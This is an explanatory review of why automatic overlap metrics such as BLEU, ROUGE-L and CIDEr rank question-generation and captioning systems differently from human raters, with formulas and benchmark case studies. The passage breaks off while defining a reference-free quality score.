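# Why match-based scores and human judgements disagree on generated questions and captions

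## How generated questions and captions are scored

Question generation means writing a question from a passage of text, often one that a given answer must fit. Image captioning means describing a picture in a sentence. Teachers can use generated questions to make reading tests, and captions can tell a blind person what a photograph shows. Researchers also treat both tasks as tests of how well a program has understood the text or picture.

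Neither question generation nor captioning has a single right output. Two people looking at the same photograph will rarely write the same sentence. Evaluators therefore usually have someone write a reference, meaning a question or caption for the same input, and use a formula to measure how much the program's words overlap with it. This match-based score takes almost no effort to recompute after every change to a model. Human judging is much slower. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), estimated that even a simple large-scale check of machine-written summaries would take over 3,000 hours of labour.

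A match-based score can replace human judgement only if the two agree about which system is better, and sometimes they don't. In a ranking reversal, the score ranks system A above system B, but human raters rank B above A. The puzzling reversals are those in which A is a fine-tuned model and B is a prompted one.

A fine-tuned model is a pretrained model trained further on the benchmark's own examples, so that it assigns a higher probability to the exact words of the references. *Goal-Driven Text Descriptions for Images* (Luo, 2021) recounts that developers also came to train some captioning systems by reinforcement learning, with the score itself as the reward. A prompted model is a general model that gets no such training, only an instruction ("write a question about this passage whose answer is 'gravity'") and either no examples (zero-shot) or a few (few-shot). The fine-tuned model is trained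 on tens of thousands of references from the same pool of writers who produced the test references, while the prompted model is given a handful at most, unless its pretraining data included public copies of the benchmark.

### The benchmarks and their references

Most work on question generation reuses question-answering data, with the passage and answer as the input and the question as the target. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the best-known source, SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset), from 536 Wikipedia articles. It has 107,785 question-answer pairs, and every answer is a stretch of text from the passage. One passage explains that precipitation forms when droplets collide with other drops or ice crystals within a cloud. For the answer "within a cloud", the crowdworker wrote "Where do water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation?" A program that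 wrote "Where do small droplets merge into precipitation?" would also have produced a valid question.

The crowdworkers had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions. The instructions told them to use their own words and encouraged hard questions, and the interface disabled copy and paste from the paragraph. For the development and test sets, Rajpurkar and colleagues then collected at least two more answers to each question, but no more questions, because they were grading answers. Anyone who reuses SQuAD for question generation therefore usually has only one reference question for each passage and answer.

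HotpotQA has the same limitation. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) gathered about 113,000 Wikipedia-based question-answer pairs whose questions require facts from more than one document. *F1 is Not Enough!* (2020) gives the split as 90,564 training questions, 7,405 development questions and two hidden test sets of 7,405 each. The hidden sets can't be used for question generation because the system takes the answer as input, and those answers aren't public. *QAScore* (2022) explains that researchers therefore commonly test on the development set and take a new validation set from the training data. They also have to choose whether to give the system the full passages for a question, which average 41 sentences, or only the marked supporting facts, which average 8. Two published HotpotQA scores may therefore come from tasks of quite different difficulty.

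Captioning has more human-written references to score against. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, collected five captions for every image in COCO, a set of everyday photographs from Flickr, and 40 captions for each of 5,000 randomly chosen test images. One image has the caption "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building"; a different annotator might well have written about a city street or a parked coach. Annotators had to describe the important parts of the scene in at least eight words. They could not start with "There is", use proper names, or guess what had happened before or would happen next. Most papers use a standard split which, by Luo's count, has 113,287 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing.

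### What the scores compute

BLEU, the oldest of the common scores, comes from machine translation. It asks what fraction of the n-grams in the output, meaning runs of *n* consecutive words, also occur in a reference. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, slightly simplified, let $c_i$ be the output for item $i$, let $s_{ij}$ be its $j$-th reference, and let $h_g(x)$ be the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in $x$. The precision for n-grams of length $n$ is

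$$p_n=\frac{\sum_i\sum_g \min\big(h_g(c_i),\ \max_j h_g(s_{ij})\big)}{\sum_i\sum_g h_g(c_i)}$$

The minimum in the numerator is the "clipping". Without it, an output that consisted of "the the the" would have perfect one-word precision against any reference containing "the"; with it, the output gets credit once. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the precisions for one to four words and multiplies it by a brevity penalty $b$:

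$$\text{BLEU}=b\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4},\qquad b=\min\big(1,\ e^{\,1-l_S/l_C}\big)$$

where $l_C$ is the total length of the outputs and $l_S$ that of the references. The penalty is there because precision alone favours short outputs: a program that wrote only the words it was sure of would score very well.

Suppose a passage is about Bram Stoker, the answer is "Bram Stoker", and the reference question is "Who wrote the novel Dracula". If a system writes "Who wrote the novel Emma", its question matches the reference on 4/5 of its words, 3/4 of its two-word runs, 2/3 of its three-word runs and 1/2 of its four-word runs. The product of these fractions is 1/5. The two questions are the same length, so the penalty is 1, and BLEU is the fourth root of 0.2, or about 0.67. That is a high score for a single sentence, even though the question asks about the wrong book.

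A second system writes "Which author created Dracula", which asks for the right thing. One of its four words matches the reference, but no sequence of two or more words does. BLEU is therefore zero, because it takes a geometric mean and some of the precisions are zero. Smoothing reduces this problem but doesn't change the order. If we add one to the numerator and denominator of each precision except the single-word one, the good question rises to about 0.25 and the bad one to about 0.75.

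The example is contrived and doesn't show how often real systems get the name wrong, but it does show what the formula measures. Three of the four precisions reward an output for matching runs of consecutive words in the reference, and a wrong name at the end of the sentence breaks only one run of each length.

In practice, researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, summing the counts in $p_n$ over all outputs before dividing. A paraphrase with no matching pair of words then lowers its system's score without reducing it to zero, because it adds three two-word runs to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. These reductions add up for a system that often paraphrases.

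ROUGE-L, one of several scores in Lin's package for judging summaries, drops the demand for unbroken runs. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both sentences in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of $m$ words and an output of $n$ words,

$$R=\frac{\text{LCS}}{m},\qquad P=\frac{\text{LCS}}{n},\qquad \text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)RP}{R+\beta^2P}$$

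The constant $\beta$ sets how much recall counts relative to precision; the COCO evaluation server uses 1.2. The Emma question shares "who wrote the novel" with the reference and scores 0.80. The paraphrase shares only "Dracula" and scores about 0.22, which is above zero this time but still far lower. Taking word order into account only partly protects against nonsense. In Lin's example, with $\beta=1$, "the gunman kill police" still scores 0.5 against the reference "police killed the gunman".

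CIDEr is the one score of the three made for captions. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, wanted it to measure how close a caption comes to what most people would write about an image, and they gave more weight to telling words than to common ones. The weight of an n-gram in a sentence is its share of that sentence's n-grams (term frequency) times the logarithm of the number of images in the dataset divided by the number whose references contain it (inverse document frequency). The product goes by the name tf-idf. Each sentence becomes a list of such weights, $g^n$, and the score is the cosine similarity between the output's list and each reference's list, averaged over the $m$ references:

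$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c_i,S_i)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c_i)\cdot g^n(s_{ij})}{\lVert g^n(c_i)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_{ij})\rVert}$$

The final figure is the plain mean of $\text{CIDEr}_1$ to $\text{CIDEr}_4$.

The weighting changes which Dracula question wins on single words, but not which wins overall. In an imagined set of 1,000 passages, "who", "which" and "the" each appear in the references for 500 passages, "wrote", "created", "novel" and "author" each in those for 20, and each book title in those for one. On single words, the paraphrase now wins with a cosine of about 0.60 against 0.40, because it shares the rarest word with the reference. But it shares no runs of two or more words, so its other three terms are zero. The Emma question shares three two-word runs with the reference. Each contains "wrote" or "novel", so none can appear in the references for more than 20 passages. Even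 if all three are that common, they add 0.49 to the Emma question's total, which puts it ahead by about 0.89 to 0.60 before longer runs are counted.

COCO's server runs a variant, CIDEr-D, which Vedantam and colleagues designed after noticing that long sentences full of repeated safe words could inflate the original. It clips counts as BLEU does, leaves word endings alone where plain CIDEr reduces words to their stems, and multiplies each similarity by a penalty that depends on the difference in length between output and reference. With the standard setting, a caption ten words longer than the reference keeps about a quarter of its credit, however accurate the extra words are. (A constant factor of ten brings the results into the range of the other scores.)

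Two other common scores are METEOR and BERTScore. METEOR aligns the words of the output and reference one to one, accepting shared stems, synonyms and listed paraphrases as well as exact matches. It then lowers the score if the matched words are scattered in many separate pieces. BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses a pretrained language model to turn each word in its context into a vector, pairs every word with the most similar word in the other sentence, and averages those similarities into a precision, a recall and their harmonic mean. Zhang and colleagues hoped to fix errors like those of BLEU and METEOR, which both rate "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" when the reference is "people like foreign cars". BERTScore is less strict about wording than the n-gram scores, but all five scores compare the output only with a reference, without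 using the passage or the image.

When Chen and colleagues held back one human caption per test image and scored it against the other five, the human captions got a BLEU of 0.217, counting runs of up to four words. A captioning system that scores 0.2 may therefore match the references about as well as a person does. A BLEU of 0.3 doesn't mean that 30% of the captions are right.

### How people judge

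Raters judge outputs in several ways, and the method affects what they measure. On a rating scale, they give each output a number, typically from 1 to 5, for overall quality or for one property at a time. For questions, the usual properties are fluency, relevance to the passage and whether the given answer really answers the question. The COCO captioning challenge of 2015 asked raters to score correctness and amount of detail on separate five-point scales. Luo also lists the challenge's other measures, including the share of captions that raters found as good as or better than a human one, and the share that passed as human-written. A system can easily rank above others on detail and below them on correctness, so a finding that people preferred it means little without knowing what they were asked.

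A rubric gives raters descriptions instead of bare numbers. One that Luo cites for captions has four levels: the caption describes the image without errors, describes it with minor errors, is loosely related to it, or is unrelated to it. Rubrics help raters use the scale in the same way, but someone must decide in advance which faults count. The Conceptual Captions Challenge instead asked raters a single yes-or-no question, whether this was a good caption for the image, and checked the answers against finer ratings of helpfulness and correctness.

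In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two outputs for the same input and picks one. People find this easier than applying a rating scale consistently, and it works well for comparing two systems, but it can't show whether both outputs are poor. Vedantam and colleagues used two forms of it. In one, 11 people per pair saw the image and chose the better description. In the other, people saw no image and chose which of two captions was more similar to a third, written by a human, and the majority of three votes decided each comparison. The two forms often produced different winners, because people don't always prefer the captions that most resemble human-written ones. Recently, researchers have also replaced human raters with judge models, which are language or vision-language models prompted to rate or compare outputs.

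However the question is put, raters differ, and inter-rater agreement measures by how much. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict, but luck inflates it. If each of two raters accepts 90% of captions at random, they will agree on 82% of them without reading any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With observed agreement $p_o$ and chance agreement $p_e$,

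$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two raters agree on 88% of captions and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is only 0.06/0.18, or about 0.33.

Disagreement among raters also limits how closely a score can be expected to match their judgements. Vedantam and colleagues tested how well people's similarity choices on one half of the references predicted their choices on the other half. On photographs, people's choices predicted the other half correctly 90% of the time, and CIDEr did so 82% of the time. On clip-art scenes the figures were 83% and 82%, so CIDEr had almost no room to improve on that test.

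### Agreement on single outputs and on whole systems

Researchers can measure a score's agreement with human raters at two levels. Item-level agreement is how often the score and the raters agree on single outputs, or on which of two outputs for the same input is better. System-level agreement is how closely a ranking of systems by their average score on a test set matches the raters' ranking. A score can agree well with raters at one level and poorly at the other.

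Suppose three systems each write one question for each of three passages. Each cell of the table gives the raters' mark out of 5, then a match-based score out of 100.

| System | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 / 20 | 3 / 95 | 4 / 20 | 4 / 45 |
| B | 3 / 30 | 4 / 45 | 2 / 30 | 3 / 35 |
| C | 1 / 25 | 2 / 25 | 3 / 25 | 2 / 25 |

The systems rank in the same order, A, B, C, by mean human rating and by mean score, so system-level agreement is perfect. Within passages, however, the question that raters preferred has the higher score in only three of nine pairs, fewer than the 4.5 expected by chance. System A has the highest mean score because one of its questions happened to match the reference almost word for word.

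A score can agree with raters on most items and still reverse their ranking of two models. Suppose raters compare questions from a fine-tuned model and a prompted model on five passages, and prefer the prompted model's question on three. If the score agrees with them on every passage except one of those three, item-level agreement is 80%, but the score ranks the fine-tuned model first, three passages to two.

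Averaging over a large test set cancels errors that fall at random on all systems, so a score that is unreliable on any one caption can still rank systems well. But if the score slightly underrates one system's way of writing on every item, averaging doesn't remove the error, and a larger test set makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

BLEU can agree with human judgement much more closely on whole systems than on single sentences. In the German-to-English part of a 2018 translation evaluation, Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.971 between BLEU and human judgement across 16 systems, and 0.415 on single sentences. The size of the gap isn't exact, because the first figure is Pearson's coefficient and the second is Kendall's, which is roughly the share of pairs that the score orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. Match-based scores do about as well or worse on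 single captions. For Flickr8k-Expert, a standard set of rated captions, *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) lists Kendall correlations of 0.31 for BLEU and 0.44 for CIDEr.

Item-level figures also depend on which pairs the raters saw. When Vedantam and colleagues paired a correct human caption with one from another image, BLEU scores matched people's choices 97.7% of the time. For two machine-written captions of the same image, BLEU matched 63.6% of the time and CIDEr 72.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing models means comparing machine outputs, so an overall accuracy that includes the easy pairs overstates how well a metric does this. Across the five captioning systems in the same study, CIDEr's system-level correlation with human judgements was 0.98, but five systems is very few, and the CIDEr ranking still differed from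 the raters' in the order of two of them.

A score that agrees well with human judgements at the system level in one setting may not do so in another. For twelve entries in the 2015 COCO challenge, Zhang and colleagues list each score's correlation with the share of captions that raters found at least as good as human ones. The correlations were 0.606 for METEOR, 0.438 for CIDEr, 0.090 for ROUGE-L and −0.019 for BLEU. With only twelve systems, one odd entry can shift a correlation considerably, but BLEU would be unlikely to score near zero if it tracked caption quality as well as it tracked German-to-English translation quality.

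## Benchmarks where the scores and the raters disagree

### School questions

In a test on Indian school textbooks, a fine-tuned model had higher scores than a prompted one, but raters preferred the prompted one. Maity, Deroy and Sarkar (2023), in *Harnessing the Power of Prompt-based Techniques for Generating School-Level Questions*, wanted questions that make pupils explain and reason, and thought SQuAD and HotpotQA unsuitable. Two graduate students therefore wrote 3,502 questions with answers from textbooks in history, geography, economics, environmental studies and science for the sixth to twelfth school years. In this dataset, called EduProbe, a model receives the answer, which averages about 55 words, and has to write the question.

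The students also gave each question two hints, which Maity and colleagues call prompts. The long prompt is a phrase that covers the passage's main theme, and the short prompt is a noun phrase from near its beginning. For a passage on purchasing power parity, the long prompt is "purchasing power parity helps", the short prompt is "purchasing power", and the reference question is "What does purchasing power parity do?" The fine-tuned models also received these hints, so "prompt" in this sense doesn't distinguish prompted models from fine-tuned ones.

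Maity and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models (T5, BART, MBART and Pegasus) on 80% of the data, once with the long prompt, once with the short one and once with neither. They also gave two OpenAI models, Text-Davinci-003 (Davinci) and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a one-line instruction to generate a question from the passage and the hint, if there was one, with no examples. For a human baseline, two high school teachers worked together on the same task.

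Two other teachers and three high school students then each rated 1,800 questions, 100 per model and setting. They gave marks from 1 to 5 for grammaticality, appropriateness (whether the question makes sense in itself), relevance to the passage or hint, complexity (how much thought an answer takes) and novelty (how far the question departs from the reference). BLEU is on a scale of 0 to 100 here.

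| Hint | Writer | BLEU | Grammar | Appropriate | Relevant | Complex | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Teachers | 46.57 | 4.95 | 4.97 | 4.48 | 3.98 | 3.10 |
| Long | T5 (fine-tuned) | 42.97 | 4.14 | 4.02 | 3.93 | 3.53 | 2.93 |
| Long | Davinci (prompted) | 23.24 | 4.91 | 4.70 | 4.26 | 3.97 | 3.73 |
| Short | Teachers | 24.92 | 4.94 | 4.95 | 4.43 | 4.16 | 4.08 |
| Short | T5 (fine-tuned) | 21.15 | 4.80 | 4.62 | 4.20 | 3.96 | 3.67 |
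| Short | Davinci (prompted) | 20.86 | 4.89 | 4.80 | 4.31 | 4.12 | 3.93 |
| None | Teachers | 23.49 | 4.93 | 4.96 | 4.29 | 4.13 | 4.25 |
| None | T5 (fine-tuned) | 21.59 | 4.65 | 4.45 | 3.92 | 3.57 | 3.84 |
| None | Davinci (prompted) | 20.44 | 4.90 | 4.61 | 4.18 | 4.25 | 4.05 |

With the long prompt, T5 scores almost 20 BLEU points higher than Davinci but lower on all five human ratings. The novelty and complexity ratings deserve less weight, because a question is rated more novel the further it is from the reference, which nearly guarantees disagreement with BLEU, and a more complex question isn't always better for a pupil. But Davinci also leads by 0.77 on grammaticality, 0.68 on appropriateness and 0.33 on relevance, all of which a teacher would want.

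The raters agreed only moderately. Fleiss's kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, was 0.49 for grammaticality, 0.44 for relevance, 0.43 for appropriateness, 0.39 for complexity and 0.32 for novelty. These values understate the agreement, because Fleiss's kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Averaging over 100 questions and five raters also reduces the effect of random disagreement. Random disagreement is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 0.77, though the gap in relevance is less secure.

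The table contains a second reversal, this time between two T5 rows. T5's BLEU is twice as high with the long prompt as with the short one, but its ratings are lower on every property, and grammaticality drops from 4.80 to 4.14. Both rows use the same pretrained model and the same raters, and differ only in the hint used in training and testing.

One output in Maity and colleagues' paper suggests how this could happen. For a passage on medieval India, the reference is "What is the contribution of the medieval period to Indian history?" and the long prompt is the last nine of those eleven words. T5 generated the reference question exactly, then repeated it in a version beginning with "Have you ever wondered". Ignoring punctuation and capitals, the clipped matches are 11 of 26 words, 10 of 25 two-word runs, 9 of 24 three-word runs and 8 of 23 four-word runs, which gives a BLEU of about 39.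 Davinci generated a question about how the meeting of Indian and Islamic cultures had influenced the arts and the nation's history. That question shares no four-word run with the reference, so on its own it would score zero. T5's output also repeats itself in the paper's other long-prompt example, but in none of the four examples with a short prompt or no prompt. These six examples are consistent with repetition causing the lower grammar ratings, but they are too few to show that it did.

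The long prompt also reveals much of the reference question, averaging 6.8 words to the reference's 7.2. The teachers' BLEU falls from 46.57 with the long prompt to 24.92 with the short one and 23.49 with none, but their grammaticality rating stays within 0.02 and their relevance rating drops by only 0.19. Their questions were about equally good each time, and the long prompt roughly doubled their BLEU by supplying words from the reference. T5 had some 2,800 training examples from which to learn that the prompt's words tend to reappear in the question. Davinci's instruction didn't mention this, and its BLEU is only 2.8 points higher with the long prompt than with none.

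Without the long prompt, T5 and Davinci are nearly level on BLEU. T5 scores 21.15 and Davinci 20.86 with the short prompt, and 21.59 and 20.44 with no prompt. Raters still put Davinci ahead on every criterion, but with the short prompt its leads are only 0.09 to 0.26. The large reversal on EduProbe therefore depends on the long prompt, which contains much of the answer key.

Other reversals are less dramatic. With the short prompt, the fine-tuned BART has the highest BLEU of the six models, 21.82, but its grammaticality rating of 3.78 is more than a full point below Davinci's. BLEU rankings and human ratings also differ when the prompted models are left out. With the long prompt, Pegasus has the lowest BLEU of the four fine-tuned models, 27.78, but the highest ratings for grammaticality and appropriateness.

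Most of Davinci's questions must have been far shorter than the two long-prompt examples printed in the paper, which run to nearly 40 words each. ROUGE-L precision can't exceed the reference's length divided by the output's, so if Davinci usually wrote 40 words against references of seven, its precision would be below 0.2. Maity and colleagues report 0.499. The examples could therefore mislead a reader into thinking Davinci scored low because it usually wrote questions that long.

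### Photographs and human captions

The best-documented reversals on COCO are cases where match-based scores rank human-written captions below machine-written ones that raters consider worse. In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) randomly selected 500 test images and collected five captions for each, one written by a person and four by captioning systems trained for the benchmark. Their rating scheme, THumB, has two main marks from 1 to 5. Precision measures how accurate the caption is, and recall measures how much of the picture's important content it covers. The total is the average of the two, minus small penalties for bad English, wordiness or offensive remarks about people's looks.

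The rubric prevents a single error from lowering both precision and recall. If a caption calls an otter a dog, it loses marks for precision, but the rater corrects the mistake before judging recall. Without that rule, a vague but accurate caption such as "there is something on something" might score as well as an informative one with a mistake in it.

Four of the paper's authors rated the captions in shuffled order. One rater marked all the captions for an image, and a second checked the marks. Kappa was 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall, well above the EduProbe values, but it probably overstates agreement because the second rater was checking existing marks rather than starting afresh. Kasai and colleagues report CIDEr multiplied by 100.

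| Captions by | Total | Precision | Recall | CIDEr | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.56 | 4.82 | 4.35 | 111.5 | 26.2 |
| VinVL-large | 4.25 | 4.54 | 3.97 | 141.8 | 33.3 |
| VinVL-base | 4.21 | 4.47 | 3.95 | 138.4 | 32.3 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.06 | 4.35 | 3.77 | 128.5 | 31.6 |
| Up-Down | 3.88 | 4.29 | 3.50 | 110.7 | 28.4 |

VinVL-large scores 30 CIDEr points higher than the human captions, but raters scored it 0.31 lower, with 90% confidence intervals of about ±0.04. The human captions' CIDEr score is roughly level with that of Up-Down, the system the raters liked least. The human caption under test was taken from the usual five references, and every caption was scored against the remaining four, so the human captions were not at a disadvantage from having fewer references to match.

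One photograph shows a broken fire hydrant. Two machine captions say that a red fire hydrant is letting out water on a street, one using the verb "spewing" and the other "spraying". The human caption reads "A busted red fire hydrant spewing water all over a street creating a rainbow." Raters give all three full marks for precision. They give the machine captions 3 for recall because they leave out the rainbow, and the human caption 5. CIDEr gives the human caption 120.5, the "spewing" caption 139.2 and the "spraying" caption 205.2. Changing one verb to a near-synonym raised the score by 66 points, and the human caption scored lowest even though it was the only one to mention the most striking thing in the picture.

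The captions that raters preferred in THumB were written by people, not by a prompted model. The study shows that CIDEr can rank trained captioners above better writing, but it doesn't show that a prompted model would write better captions or that CIDEr would also rank them too low. Kasai and colleagues also found that CIDEr and BLEU ranked the four machine systems in the same order as the raters did, and misplaced only the human captions.

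The same thing had happened six years earlier, in the 2015 COCO captioning challenge. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) reports that the organisers gathered 255,000 judgements of captions from the 15 entries, from humans and from a random baseline. Three people answered each of five questions about the captions. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) gives the results for people and for the leading systems. Among the systems, the paper's own entry, from Google, shared first place with Microsoft's.

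| Measure | Google's entry | People |
|---|---|---|
| As good as or better than a human caption | 27.3% | 63.8% |
| Passed as human-written | 31.7% | 67.5% |
| Correctness (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 4.84 |
| Detail (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.43 |

On the first measure, the human captions score 63.8% rather than 100% because one person's caption is often judged worse than another's. They were still more than twice as likely as Google's to be judged at least as good as a person's caption. On CIDEr with five references per image, however, the human captions scored 0.854 and came eighth, while the top entry scored 0.943. With 40 references per image, the human captions came sixth on CIDEr and thirteenth out of 16 on BLEU. Anderson and colleagues, using only the 1,000 images from the human evaluation, ranked them seventh on CIDEr.

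Anderson and colleagues also correlate each score with each kind of judgement, over the 15 entries and the human captions. CIDEr's correlation was 0.81 with correctness but −0.21 with detail, and BLEU's correlations were 0.58 and −0.63. The correlation with the share of captions judged at least as good as a human one was 0.43 for CIDEr and 0.05 for BLEU.

These low correlations don't prove that BLEU couldn't tell a good captioner from a bad one. Among the 16 sets of captions, the human set is an outlier, with a high rating and a low BLEU score, and one such point can pull a correlation to zero by itself. The same probably applies to BLEU's near-zero correlation over twelve entries, which Zhang and colleagues list and which *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reported earlier. The significance values in that paper fit thirteen data points rather than twelve,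 so the human captions seem to be included. Cui and colleagues also had no access to the test references, so they correlated scores on one set of images with ratings of captions for another, which further weakens the result.

The scores matched human judgements better when they compared only trained systems. Vinyals and colleagues noticed that better captioners generally had higher scores, and their entry came first on both CIDEr and human judgement. In both the 2015 challenge and THumB, then, match-based scores on COCO could rank systems that had learned from the same captions but misjudged writers who hadn't.

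### Fine-tuned captioners against prompted models

Like people, a prompted model hasn't learned from the benchmark's captions, so CIDEr may underrate it as it underrates them. A direct test would compare a prompted model with a captioner fine-tuned on COCO, using both CIDEr and human preferences. A non-exhaustive search found no such study.

Two papers come close. *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations* (2024) has both CIDEr scores and people's rankings for captions of photographs from the VizWiz dataset, but all its models are zero-shot. *Personalizing Multimodal Large Language Models for Image Captioning* (2024) compares zero-shot LLaVA with a version fine-tuned on COCO, and its sample captions favour the fine-tuned version. The zero-shot captions are longer and more detailed but often describe things that aren't in the picture, while the fine-tuned ones are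 brief and get the main content right. A few samples aren't enough to show which people would prefer overall, but they give reason to doubt that the zero-shot model always writes the better caption.

The closest full comparison uses a different kind of picture, figures from scientific papers. In *Do Large Multimodal Models Solve Caption Generation for Scientific Figures?*, Hsu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) worked with 476,389 figures from the 2023 SciCap Challenge. The reference is the caption written by the source paper's authors, and systems also receive the paragraphs that mention the figure. The study reports BLEU and ROUGE but not CIDEr.

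Its main fine-tuned model is again Pegasus, a summariser that takes the paragraphs as input but not the figure. The prompted model is GPT-4V, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images. For computer science papers, Pegasus scores 0.118 on BLEU and GPT-4V scores 0.017. On ROUGE-2, the share of matching two-word sequences, Pegasus scores 0.244 and GPT-4V scores 0.124. Pegasus leads on both metrics in all eight subject areas.

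Hsu and colleagues then paid three professional editors of technical papers to rank six captions for each of 100 figures by how well they convey the figure's message. All three editors preferred GPT-4V's captions. The original captions, which served as the references, came second and Pegasus's third. Unlike in COCO and EduProbe, the editors preferred a machine's captions to the references themselves, so the score measured closeness to captions they considered second best.

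There was another reversal below third place, between fine-tuned systems. NJUST, the team that won the challenge, had trained part of its system to raise a length-adjusted version of ROUGE-2, the score that decided the contest. Its system beat Pegasus on that score, but the editors ranked it lower.

Because readers tend to favour longer captions, Hsu and colleagues ran the ranking twice more with limits on GPT-4V's length. In one run, on computer science papers, they asked for 25 words, and GPT-4V's captions averaged 25.8 words against the authors' 25.5. In the other, they told it to write no more words than the author had, but its captions averaged 44.6 words against 39.7. The editors preferred GPT-4V both times. The first run is good evidence that length alone doesn't explain GPT-4V's lead over the authors, but much weaker evidence about its lead over Pegasus, whose computer science captions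 average about 12 tokens (words or pieces of words). The editors never compared GPT-4V with a fine-tuned model at equal length.

GPT-4V might have seen the test papers in training, so Hsu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 36,740 figures from papers posted between January and March 2024, after the model's stated cut-off. The editors again chose GPT-4V's captions. Pegasus still scored higher on BLEU, but by a smaller margin. In computer science, its score fell from 0.118 to 0.054, while GPT-4V's stayed at about 0.02.

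*Five Years of SciCap* (Huang, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results from later rounds of the challenge. In 2024 the organisers used human judges on 200 figures and split the contest into tracks for long and short captions. The teams' systems beat the papers' authors in the long-caption track but lost to them in the short-caption track. Huang and colleagues suspect that the familiar preference for longer captions explains the difference.

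In 2025 the task was to write captions in the style of a paper's authors, with up to three other figures from the same paper as samples. Teams succeeded in imitating the authors according to the automatic scores, but human judges consistently preferred the captions that GPT-4o wrote without imitating anyone. This is the most recent case here in which getting closer to the references made raters like a system's captions less, though it isn't strictly a comparison of fine-tuned and prompted models, because a system can pick up a style from samples in its input as well as from fine-tuning. The effect may depend on the number of samples. In a separate test on the same data, judges preferred captions written with one sample figure to those written with none or with all of them.

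### What else differs between the models

In both direct comparisons, the prompted model had advantages besides not being fine-tuned on the references. According to Maity and colleagues, Davinci has 175 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as T5, which has about 770 million. The two models were also pretrained differently. Raters might therefore have preferred Davinci's questions regardless of how T5 was fine-tuned. Similar advantages might also explain why readers preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of smaller fine-tuned models.

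In the SciCap study, GPT-4V saw the figure and Pegasus didn't. Hsu and colleagues also gave three editors pairs of GPT-4V captions, one written with the image and one from the paragraphs alone. The editors ranked the caption written with the image higher in 82.5%, 66% and 56% of cases, respectively. Some of GPT-4V's lead over Pegasus may therefore come from seeing the figure.

Model size can't explain the difference between T5's two results on EduProbe, because both versions use the same pretrained model, and the one with the higher BLEU still got the lower ratings. But both versions are fine-tuned, so they can't show how fine-tuning changed T5's questions. For that, raters would have to compare questions from one model before and after it was trained on the references. Maity and colleagues planned to fine-tune general models such as Davinci, but their 2023 ratings cover Davinci only in its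 prompted form.

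## The view that references cover too few of the acceptable outputs

A passage and an answer allow many good questions, and a photograph allows many good captions. A benchmark records only one question or five captions for each item, and a match-based score counts any departure from them as an error. On this view, scores and raters disagree because a prompted model often writes a good question that no annotator wrote.

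A task can have a huge number of acceptable outputs even when it fixes their meaning. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work suggesting that one sentence may have billions of valid translations. In the paper's example, the reference is "This did not bother anybody" and a system writes "Nobody was bothered by this", which is adequate but shares only the word "this" with the reference. Someone writing a question has even more freedom than a translator, because they also choose which facts to use as clues to the answer.

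For scores that take the best match among the references, the argument can be made exact. In notation adapted from Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, let $Y$ be the set of all acceptable outputs for an input, $R$ the references that the benchmark records, and $M(\hat y,r)$ the match between an output $\hat y$ and a reference $r$. If the references are all acceptable, then

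$$S_R(\hat y)=\max_{r\in R}M(\hat y,r)\ \le\ \max_{y\in Y}M(\hat y,y)=S_Y(\hat y)$$

An acceptable output belongs to $Y$ and matches itself perfectly, so any score it loses under $S_R$ is due to missing references. If every system lost the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. The ranking reverses only if the better system loses more than the worse one, by a margin larger than its true lead. Having few references therefore makes scores noisy, but it reverses a ranking only if the missing outputs are mostly of the kind that the better system writes.

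### New questions for old passages

If the view is right, a question written by a second person following the same instructions should score low against the first person's question. Nguyen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation*, gave fluent English speakers the passages and answers for 748 SQuAD items, 96 HotpotQA items and 43 items from quizzes on the video-lesson site TED-Ed. The annotators wrote a question for each item, then saw the clue words (words from the passage that also appear in the original reference) and wrote another question using them.

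The fine-tuned model was BART-base, which has 139 million parameters. The prompted model was GPT-3.5 with ten training examples in its prompt. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a version of BART with the clue words marked in its input.

To check whether questions that differ from the reference are actually worse, they built a quality score that doesn't compare a question with its reference. The score, NACo, has a language model (GPT-3.5 in these results) read the passage and try to answer the question. Naturalness $n$ is 1 if the model finds a clear, grammatical question and 0 if not. Answerability $a$ is the word overlap between the model's answer and the intended one. Complexity $c$ compares the number of reasoning steps the model took, $k$, with the most common number for the dataset's own questions, $k^*$:

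$$c=1-\frac{|k-k^*|}{\max(k,k^*)},\qquad \text{NACo}=\tfrac13(n+a+c)$$

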